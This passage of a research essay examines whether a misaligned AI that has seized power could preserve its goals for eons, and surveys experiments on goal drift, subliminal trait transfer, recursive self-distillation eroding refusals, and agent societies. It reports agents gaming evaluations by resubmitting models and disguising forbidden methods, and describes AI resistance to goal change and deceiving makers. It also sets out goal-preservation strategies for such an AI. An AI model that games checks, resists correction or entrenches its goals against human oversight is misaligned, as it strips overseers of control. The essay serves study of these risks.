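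Silent faults do occur, though, and the codes that protect memory miss some of them. If a chip miscalculates, the memory stores the wrong answer. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) finds that recomputing the latest training step can effectively limit the damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) finds that the faults with the largest immediate effect aren't always the most harmful, since some errors fade as training goes on while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. Its method kept two small models close to the results of fault-free training. That may not be enough for an AI that wants to preserve a goal exactly, because these results measure how well a model performs, not what it would pursue. But a patient AI could run every step on several different machines and accept only identical answers.

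People might also try to create a shared fault on purpose. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts that error correction could preserve a digital ruler's values indefinitely, and therefore proposes targeting it. Designers could add random noise to an AI's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or build in regular restarts or a limited lifespan. The group concedes that noise would probably make the AI worse at everything, and that a built-in restart would not work on an AI that could modify its own architecture. A restart might even strengthen a lock-in, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting AI systems to an earlier state as one way to preserve goals.

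### Would self-replicating machines break down?

A related argument comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that flies to another star, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onward. Such probes could spread through the galaxy in a few million years, yet nobody has found one in the Solar System. In *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, Axel Kowald (2015) suggests that the probes break down before spreading that far, through a runaway build-up of errors called an error catastrophe.

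Kowald borrows the idea from biology. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last, until the cell can no longer make proteins. If their accuracy is above a critical threshold, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells. Kowald thinks probes would fall below the threshold. In his illustrative model, each generation loses 5% of its function, and a probe at 10% can't reproduce. Since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1, the line dies out after 45 generations. With stars five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home.

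This doesn't conflict with the petabyte calculation, because the decay Kowald describes happens "without a single bit being changed". The machines that read the blueprint get worse at building what it specifies. He also assumes that the probes never question their mission, so in his scenario the hardware fails while the goal stays intact.

His model assumes that nobody repairs the loss. If each new probe instead checks its parts against the intact blueprint and restores half of its missing function, function settles at about 95%. Kowald accepts that such a probe is possible. He expects nobody to build one, because makers who live for a few thousand years at most would want quick results from nearby stars and wouldn't put effort into accuracy that mattered only later. An AI that doesn't age and wants to hold power for a billion years has the opposite incentive.

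Maintaining and copying the hardware may still be difficult. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) suggests that ageing materials and incomplete supply chains would stop probes from copying themselves, and questions whether any material could survive a voyage of 10,000 years or more. If so, an AI might have trouble spreading to other stars. These doubts apply much less to an AI that stays on Earth, with mines, factories and spare parts within reach.

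### Correct processing can still change a goal

Error correction ensures that a machine stores data faithfully and runs its programs as written, but, as Forethought acknowledges, it doesn't prevent changes that come from processing data correctly. Suppose an AI's goal is spread through the same weights that it updates as it learns. Five copies could study the same new evidence, make no arithmetical mistakes, and all end up with the same slightly different goal. A vote among the copies would be unanimous, and from then on the daily resets would protect the new goal instead of the old one. Comparison with an untouched copy in the archive would reveal the change, but redundancy couldn't show whether the AI had gone wrong or had learned something.

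## Would the AI's goals drift as it learns and builds successors?

An AI that rules a changing world must keep learning new facts and revising its rules of thumb, and each revision changes it a little. How much this threatens its goal depends on how the AI stores the goal, and Forethought considers two possibilities. The goal might be stored separately, perhaps as a utility function (a formula that scores possible outcomes), so that learning doesn't change it. Finnveden has said that such a goal would be simple to preserve, because the AI would only need to store one file with enough redundancy. Or the AI might resemble people, whose values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. Learning changes all of these, so it can change the values too.

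Suppose an AI learned to run paperclip factories by acquiring thousands of habits, such as keeping the machines busy, stocking plenty of wire and distrusting anyone who wants to cut output. Together these habits produce paperclips, at least in the kind of factory where the AI learned them. Over the following centuries, the AI revises the habits one at a time. Each revision makes sense given the other habits, but the AI ends up caring about busy machines and hardly at all about what they make. This is value drift if the AI's earlier self would have rejected that outcome, even though no data was corrupted and the AI never decided to give up paperclips.

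Forethought lists hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments as reasons people's values change. It suggests that evolution favoured at least some of this flexibility because it helped our ancestors. An AI needn't go hungry, grow old or want to fit in, but it still needs new information, so that source of drift remains.

Even storing the AI's goal in a separate part of the system might not stop it from drifting. *My AGI Threat Model* describes a design in which one learned part of the AI models the world and another assigns values to the concepts in that model, including abstract ones such as "differentiate both sides of the equation". If the AI froze the second part, its goal could still change, because the goal refers to concepts in the first part, which would keep learning.

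### Immortal things that change

Hanson doubts that an AI's values would be separate like this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he answers the idea that a mind that need not die will keep its values by pointing to firms, nations and software. All three can outlast their makers, yet their values change.

These examples show that immortality alone doesn't keep goals fixed, but they are weaker evidence about a ruler that is trying not to change. A firm that has lasted a century has replaced its whole staff several times, and the newcomers brought their own aims. A workforce of loyal machines would prevent that. Software changes largely because programmers rewrite it to suit what people now want, and an untouched copy on the same machine keeps doing what it always did. Individual people are the closest comparison, since one mind changes without anyone replacing it. But a person can't save a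 copy of their younger self and later ask whether it approves of how they have changed, as an AI could.

Hanson also gives a reason to think that an untidy mind might become tidier. In *On Evolved Values*, he describes human values as a "big mess of opaque habits and desires". He predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will instead have the single, simple, abstract goal of having more descendants, because an abstract goal is a better guide in varied environments. That prediction depends on selection, but an explicit goal should also help an AI in unfamiliar surroundings. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) argues that systems able to improve themselves will be driven to clarify their goals and write them down as utility functions.

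Tidying its habits into an explicit goal might keep an AI from drifting later, but the goal could also change most during that step. Many formulas fit the same habits, and the AI would have to pick one. The factory AI has always made paperclips by keeping machines busy, so it has never had to choose between the two. To write its goal down, it would have to decide how many paperclips it would give up to keep a machine busy. Its goal might hardly change after that, but what the goal was would depend on this decision.

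### The motive to stay the same

An AI would use its current goal to decide whether to accept a new one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that somebody wants to reprogram to also play checkers. The robot would resist because the change would make it play less chess. For this reason, Omohundro expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions.

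He allows some exceptions. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system would rather be modified and keep some of its goals than be completely destroyed. In both cases the system gives way because somebody else is richer or stronger, so neither exception would apply to an AI with uncontested power. They could apply earlier, while the AI was still bargaining with rivals.

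The motive to protect its goal is a good reason to expect an AI to guard against changes it can see coming. But a goal can drift gradually without the AI ever choosing to change it. The factory AI never had to decide whether to stop caring about paperclips, only how to run a factory. To catch the drift, it would have had to suspect that this long series of decisions could add up to a different goal, and check for that separately. Once it cares about busy machines, it has the same reason to protect that goal as it once had to protect the old one.

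### When the goal's concepts stop fitting the world

An AI may learn that something its goal refers to doesn't exist. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is an agent's model of what exists. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in its new model at all. The goal is still stored unchanged, but the agent can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy it.

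de Blanc proposed a way to translate a goal from the old model to the new one, and tried it on a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It discovers that the corridor has five squares. The method searches for the mapping between the two models that lets each predict the other as accurately as possible. To test a mapping, it takes a square in the new model, finds the counterpart in the old one, works out there what a step left or right would do, and translates the answer back. It also compares what the agent would see in each model. In the best of ten runs, the ends of one corridor matched the ends of the other, and the new middle square counted as roughly half of each of the two old inner squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which is the intuitive answer.

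A slightly different goal is harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third square from the left. In a corridor of four, that square is also second from the right, but in a corridor of five these are different squares. De Blanc's mapping gives full value to the second square from the right and about half value to the third from the left. That seems reasonable, but nothing in the original goal required it, and in some runs the search settled on other mappings. Two copies of an AI that each independently resolved a crisis like this could end up with different goals.

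De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model. He also describes avoiding the problem by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as the reading on a reward counter. New theories of physics don't change what the inputs are. But such a goal could make an AI's copies rivals. It might also cause difficulty if the AI replaced its sensors, a problem de Blanc leaves for others. Copies can more easily share goals about the outside world, but new discoveries can disrupt those goals.

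It is hard to say how often such crises would occur. People still wanted tables after learning that solid tables are mostly empty space, so new physics would probably be less likely to disrupt a goal about paperclips than a goal about atoms. An AI with a complete physics would also get no more surprises from it. Still, Forethought treats shifts in the meaning of concepts as a form of drift that seems especially hard to handle.

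### The successor problem

Learning usually changes an AI gradually, but building a successor could lose the AI's goal in one step. A misaligned AI that trains a more capable successor with a new design has to give that successor the intended goal. Its own makers failed at much the same task, and the AI may fail in the same way.

An AI building a successor would have some advantages over its own developers. It could inspect its own workings, but developers can already read every weight in the systems they build and struggle to work out what the weights mean. This access would help the AI only if it understood minds like its own better than people do. A stronger advantage is that it could use itself as the standard. Human developers have to express what they want through rewards, examples and instructions, all of which leave things out. The AI could give the same million dilemmas to its successor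 and to a copy of itself, and compare the answers.

Comparing a successor with the original AI wouldn't be straightforward. A more capable successor should sometimes disagree with the original because it will notice things the original missed, so a disagreement could mean either a different goal or a better plan. A successor with a different goal would also have a reason to hide it until the tests were over. The original might have deceived its own makers this way, so it would at least know to check for this.

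Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to describe mathematically how an agent could trust its successor. Their *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. The most obvious way to set this up runs into a problem in logic.

An AI that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal may want to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, because it wants the successor to think of things it couldn't. So it has to prove that any action the successor proves to be good really is good. If both use the same system of proof, the AI is trying to prove that its own proofs are always right. Löb's theorem rules this out. Under the theorem, a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system,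 then it is true" only if it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The AI could still approve a successor with a weaker system of proof, but that successor could only approve one with a still weaker system.

An AI that accepts strong evidence instead of requiring proof can avoid this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches first results for agents that maximise expected utility. One result concerns an idealised agent that chooses its whole plan at once. If outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any plan that includes self-modification has an equally good alternative with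 the same outward behaviour and no modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent that makes only one choice never has to trust a later self. Another result covers agents that decide case by case, but it depends on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

They also assume that every self-modification works as intended, so their results only address whether an agent would want to change its goals. The makers of a misaligned AI tried to give it their goals and failed, and no theorem of this kind rules out the AI failing in the same way when it builds a successor.

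### Ten thousand handovers

A small chance of such an accident becomes serious if the AI hands over power many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each handover to a newly designed successor has a 0.1% chance of losing the goal. The chance that the goal survives 1,000 handovers is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that it survives 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

Now suppose the AI checks each successor against a stored original before giving it any power, and discards those that fail. If the check misses one bad successor in 10,000, the chance of losing the goal at any one handover falls from one in a thousand to one in ten million. The goal then has a 99.9% chance of surviving 10,000 handovers.

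| Handovers | Goal survives without checks | Goal survives with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | practically never | 90% |
| 10 million | practically never | 37% |

The handovers in the table are redesigns, which the AI can limit. Running another exact copy doesn't count as one. An AI that redesigned itself every year would reach the bottom row in ten million years. One that stopped after 10,000 designs, because no better design was available, would face the 0.1% risk in total and no further risk from handovers, however long it ruled.

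Each successor has to be checked against the original AI. Suppose it is compared only with its immediate predecessor, and the test can't detect a difference of one unit or less. If each generation's goal differs from the last by one unit in a random direction, the goal will typically have moved about 100 units after 10,000 generations. If the differences all point the same way, perhaps because every design rewards the same shortcut, it will have moved 10,000 units. A comparison with the original would catch either kind of drift long before then.

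To find out whether its checks were good enough, an AI could build successors with deliberately altered goals and count how many it failed to notice. If it built 30,000 of them and caught every one, it could be about 95% confident that its checks miss fewer than one in 10,000. But it could test only for the kinds of failure it had thought of, and its own misalignment probably came from a kind its makers hadn't thought of.

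An AI can check its successors' goals carefully only when it has time. Suppose it has to build its first ten successors in a hurry, during a struggle for power, and each has a 10% chance of having the wrong goal. The original goal then has a 35% chance of being passed on correctly all ten times. If it isn't, perfect checks later will preserve some other goal, most likely one no better for surviving humans.

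### Judges, votes and supervisors

In Forethought's account, an institution made up of many AI systems could keep its goals even if some of those systems drift. It would give less power to systems that have been learning for a long time and more to those that have barely changed.

The most important safeguard is to restart the stored original mind as a judge whenever a decision is unclear or the stakes are high. The judge has had no time to drift and learns only what it needs for the case. Ordinary workers can then have the simpler aim of doing whatever the judge would recommend and asking when they aren't sure. Forethought tentatively prefers this to giving every worker its own version of a complicated goal, because the versions might diverge until the workers came into conflict. A lone judge would be a single point of failure, so there could be several who settle their differences before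 anyone acts.

A judge from the distant past would need a lot of briefing, though. After a million years of change, it might need a whole education, and its goals could drift as it learned. Whoever chose the facts could also influence the verdict. Forethought suggests waking many copies of the judge, giving them the evidence in different orders and with different summaries, and letting them advise on how to brief the others. Disagreement among the copies would be a sign of drift, because it would mean the verdict depends on something they themselves would consider irrelevant.

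This is one of three signs Forethought proposes for telling drift apart from a proper response to new information. Another is that the new judgement plainly contradicts values the original had clearly stated. The third is that a less-informed copy hears a short but faithful summary of the new view and is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. That last test needs a high bar, because a short summary can make almost any good decision sound terrible. A medieval person told only that modern doctors cut open people's chests would probably object.

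Majority votes correct random drift, much as they correct random memory faults. Supervision guards against drift in systems that have to learn a great deal and can't often start afresh. Newer or less experienced systems watch them, read their thoughts if the technology allows it, and test them repeatedly. The supervisors may not understand every action, but they might still recognise and stop a catastrophic one. When a worker needs a new skill, the AI could experiment to find the smallest change to a trusted system that adds the skill, then test that version at length before using it.

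All of this has to be in place before the AI's goals drift seriously, because an AI that has come to care about keeping machines busy won't willingly wake a judge that cares about paperclips. The arrangement therefore works only if the supervisors can overrule the systems they watch, even when those systems know much more than they do.

If some argument regularly makes trusted systems change their minds, a cautious ruler could keep them away from it. Simple AI systems could learn to recognise the argument and block it. If a decision couldn't wait, the ruler could choose an option that was safe but not the best. More drastically, it could ban philosophy, or halt technological progress so that nothing new ever needed judging, whatever the other drawbacks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think drift is probably preventable because of these options, most of which a misaligned AI could use too.

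### A flaw that every copy shares

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* described a case that these safeguards handle badly. A civilisation has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. It fills space with hedonium, a hypothetical material that produces as much pleasure as possible from given resources. One of its AI systems then finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. The argument is wrong because it relies on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in the civilisation, and the new material maximises something other than pleasure.

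If the flaw was in the founding design, error correction would preserve it as reliably as the goal. Restarting the original wouldn't help, because the original would find the argument convincing too. A thousand copies would vote unanimously for the new design, whatever order they heard the evidence in, and a supervisor with the same flaw would approve it. The three signs of drift might not appear either, because the new design seems to serve the founding values better than the old one.

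Banning philosophy might keep the argument from arising, but the reader doubted that anyone could build a filter to catch all reasoning that exploits an unknown flaw. The civilisation could instead lock in the exact recipe for its present hedonium. But that recipe might already be poor, and a bad argument could still mislead the civilisation about how to produce as much hedonium as possible. Finnveden replied that an unreasonably conservative ruler could confine most of its AI systems to narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering and allow none to do anything resembling philosophy, though he said this seemed like a bad idea. The reader objected that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so it would be hard to separate engineering from philosophy.

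Finnveden was more hopeful about civilisations that keep thinking and want to get things right. He expected them to escape most mistaken beliefs if they had unlimited time, many independent reviewers and open minds. He was more pessimistic about those attached to their current views. A misaligned AI could fall into either group, because it would want to know how to get more of what it values, but its safeguards would make it distrust any argument for a new conclusion.

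A ruling AI's flaws could last longer because it has no rivals. A comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that human societies may have kept good standards of reasoning partly because competition punished bad ones, and that without it, standards can slip or drift at random. The AI would still discover engineering mistakes because its machines would break, but no such failure would reveal a mistake about what counts as pleasure or as a paperclip.

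The hedonium error may be better described as a mistake than as value drift, since the founders would have endorsed the new design if they had the same flaw. A mistake like this is easier to reverse than true drift, because a civilisation that still cares about pleasure would want to switch back as soon as it found the flaw. Until then, the same rulers would be using its resources for something its founders never wanted.

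The natural remedy, which engineers use against shared software faults, is to have reasoners of several different designs check one another. But a reasoner built differently enough to notice the AI's flaws is another newly designed mind, which might have a different goal. Exact copies have the same goal but also the same flaws. If the AI relies on copies alone, and one failed handover in a hundred involves a flaw that they all share, the goal's chance of surviving 10,000 handovers falls from 99.9% to about 90%, and adding more copies won't raise it.

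## What do experiments on today's AI systems show about goals that drift or persist?

The failure rates in the last section's handover table were guesses, because nobody has watched an AI pass its goal down through thousands of successors. But researchers have tested smaller versions of the same problems. They have tried to distract AI agents from a goal during a long task, trained chains of models on one another's output, studied groups of interacting agents, and asked AI systems to improve or judge work on other AI systems.

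None of these experiments can show how long a lock-in would last. In most of them, the goal came from a line of instructions or a short round of training, and no system was trying to preserve it. Drift under those conditions may come from weak training rather than a limit on what an AI could do. The longest chains ran for about 20 generations, and a goal that holds that long could still fail in the next thousand. The experiments are more useful as evidence of how goals get lost and which precautions help.

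### One agent over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals called for different stocks. The agent then received news stories and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to change. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of its budget the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal than it did without these messages.

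The experiment ran four models 20 times each. When the instructions merely stated the goal, agents whose goal was to seek profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and agents whose goal was to cut emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's only goal removed most of the drift.

A second test was closer to the case of the factory AI that comes to care about busy machines instead of paperclips. The agent had to pursue profit for a while so that it could cut emissions later, and then switch back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, always went back to buying low-emission stocks, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (the word-sized chunks of text that models process). Most agents were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at buying the right new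 ones.

To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that agents partly copy whatever they have been doing, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant.

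Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the first test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all of the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. This is some evidence that the earlier drift came from weak training.

The same models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Each received a record of 30 rounds in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from the profit goal, and had to continue from there. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-235B kept drifting. Some others identified the goal but pursued it badly, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a harder version with a 32-round detour, only GPT-5.1 did. Most models that failed this version spent new money correctly but didn't sell what their predecessor had bought.

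The effect depended heavily on the task. Nearly all the models recovered in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients. An agent's record of past actions can also keep it pursuing a goal that is no longer in its instructions. When Menon and colleagues let an agent seek profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch.

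If a ruling AI restarted its stored original version to judge whether it had drifted, that version could drift in the same way, from reading the files of the system it was supposed to correct.

### From one model to the next

A model can also pass on a trait to another model trained on its output. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can happen even when the output seems unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on about 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat more often than it did before training.

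Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only if the teacher and student started as the same model or as models that behaved very similarly. Their explanation is that when two models share the same starting weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student further from the teacher overall. Later work agrees that a shared origin helps a great deal, but disagrees about whether it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds no transfer between the model families OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some between different small models, usually far weaker. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any comparison student trained on neutral numbers:

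| How teacher and student are related | Students that beat every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

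Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, which carries much more information than a list of numbers. With this method, transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs.

The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they adjusted all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and takes less computing power. However, Tang and colleagues produced it by adjusting all the weights of a very small model. The effect can also depend on context. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it was given the opening instructions used in its training, and in 13% when the researchers removed them. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports no effect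 in one family of models, Ministral.

It is also unclear how closely the inherited trait resembles a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when a teacher prefers owls, a student that talks about owls may have acquired that preference or only the concept of owls. Students may even pick up a related trait, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

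Close copies influence each other most, so an AI could use them to pass on its goal, but it couldn't choose which of its traits they picked up. It might not even have to write the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model picked up a trait merely because an AI judge with that trait scored its answers, although this happened in only some of the 48 set-ups. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student. An AI that used differently built judges to catch its own flaws would therefore probably be less likely to pass those flaws on through the judges' scores.

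### Ten generations of owls

Most of these experiments stop after one generation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten. They trained copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls, had them produce number lists, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, and repeated the process. The first models mentioned owls every time they had to choose an animal. The first generation trained on numbers did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth did so 21.1% of the time. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 attempts.

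The losses also slowed, with each generation keeping about 86% of its predecessor's rate over the first few generations and about 93% over the later ones. If every further generation kept 93%, the rate would fall to 1% after roughly 42 more. It would take much longer if the losses kept slowing, and ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would ever reach zero. The three lineages also weren't typical. The researchers chose two of the founding models because an unusually large share of their answers passed the numbers-only filter. Among models trained the same way, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a lineage whose founder answered mostly in words, the trait wasn't passed on.

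The tenth generation had also inherited more than its behaviour showed. When the researchers removed the model's usual opening instructions, it never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the owl-loving direction on every question. They then measured the internal difference between the tenth generation and the original model and added it to the original. Without any opening instructions, the altered model mentioned owls 19% of the time.

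This is a problem for the idea that an AI could check a successor by giving it a million dilemmas and comparing the answers. If all the dilemmas came in the same format, the successor could pass and still carry a trait that appeared only in a different format. The AI could also vary the format and examine the successor's internals, but Vo and colleagues knew they were looking for owls and had the founding models to compare against, and the AI might have neither advantage. People trying to remove a misaligned goal from a system they had recaptured would face the same difficulty.

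### Repeated training without a fixed reference

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's traits grow or fade when each generation is trained on text written by the one before. They first gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity and a mystical, gushing tone. When every generation started again from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough training data, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 rounds. In one set of 270 trials, a trait grew markedly stronger in only 12, and when that happened the model's writing usually got worse.

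Traits reliably grew stronger when each generation instead continued from the last one's weights and was trained to prefer its recent answers to the original model's. The growth mostly stopped when training went back to restarting each generation from the original model. That supports Forethought's advice to reset AI systems regularly, but the original model here didn't have the trait. To preserve its goal, a ruling AI would have to reset to a version that already had it.

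Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a much faster loss. They started with two models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. In each round, they trained each model to answer as it would if it had also seen a short, harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The updated model then became the teacher for the next round. All the training used the same 20 harmful requests, which both models at first refused or answered safely.

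After repeated rounds of training with the cue "Excellent", one model's rate of complying with a wider set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94%, and the other's rose from 31% to 97%. Their scores on mathematics and on following instructions held up. A cue not to help had no such effect. Neither did training on randomly chosen harmless requests, although the researchers found particular harmless requests that did cause it. The reported rates are peaks, taken from the point in training where misbehaviour was worst.

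The cue contained no request for harmful behaviour, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a real example of a series of innocent-looking updates removing something the developers wanted to keep. It is also worrying that the model kept its mathematical skill, because a ruler that noticed drift only when its systems stopped working would have missed the change. But an AI that compared each round with the original model would immediately notice a jump from 31% to 97%.

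### Groups that learn from one another

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that losses like this are unavoidable in a society of AI agents that keeps improving itself while cut off from humans, so such a society can't remain safe. The paper treats safety as information about human values that the agents acquired before they were isolated. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing information can't add to what it contains about an outside source, so the agents' information about human values can never grow.

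It can shrink because each round of training uses a limited sample of what the agents produce. Suppose a cautious response appears once in every 10,000 outputs. A sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of not including it. If that happens, the next generation gets no direct training to keep the response, which may then become rarer and even more likely to be missing from the next sample.

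The theorem doesn't make the loss inevitable, though, because it rules out an increase in the information but allows it to stay constant. The argument for decline also assumes that the agents learn only from their latest output. Although a misaligned ruler would be cut off from human values, it could preserve its own by correcting later generations against the original in its archive.

Some of Wang and colleagues' evidence from real agents comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They describe agents there joining an invented lobster religion called Crustafarianism and going along with a thread about destroying human civilisation. These anecdotes don't show that the agents were safer before they arrived. Moltbook also isn't a closed society. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) explains that people can't post directly but can operate the assistants that do.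 Wang and colleagues also built two small closed systems and report that safety eroded in those.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, measured how Moltbook agents' posts changed over time and found less mutual influence than the lobster religion suggests. The average content of the site soon stabilized, but individual agents stayed very different from one another. The researchers conclude that large numbers and frequent contact aren't enough to make agents converge on a common culture.

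According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), agents that rewrite parts of themselves may lose their safety training through changes to the model's weights, the build-up of memories, or the corruption of tools and working procedures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that safety training erodes easily because developers often add it late, as a shallow layer on top of what the model has already learned. If so, these studies are weak evidence about whether a misaligned AI's goal would erode, because that goal might have formed alongside the AI's abilities and could be harder to wear away than a chatbot's refusals.

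### AI that trains and judges other AI

A misaligned AI would have to shape its successors on purpose, and current systems can already do a limited version of this for goals that humans choose. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in small open models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed and tested training methods, and built on what worked. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had not seen.

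The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

In a smaller experiment, closer to the successor problem, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained Opus model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. So a weaker AI can bring a somewhat stronger one most of the way towards a chosen standard, at least when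 it can measure that standard and the stronger model has already had some training in the same direction, as this one had.

An AI trying to pass on its own goal might not have such a measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot target a fault that is unknown or too rare to have a test. The researchers also caught agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden method. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. A ruling AI that delegated the design of its successor would have to watch for the same behaviour, perhaps from agents much better at hiding it.

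The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models acting as coding assistants inside an AI company would secretly work against their assignment, which is different from cheating for a higher score. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. The models included a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which several generations of newer models have since replaced, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

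AI systems are worse than human experts at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had expressed clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's score had a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance.

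Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, so it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals addressed the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few to show much, but Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers the question. *IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a similar weakness in more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals. The models were better at finding the directions that human researchers pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked their proposals down most on expected success.

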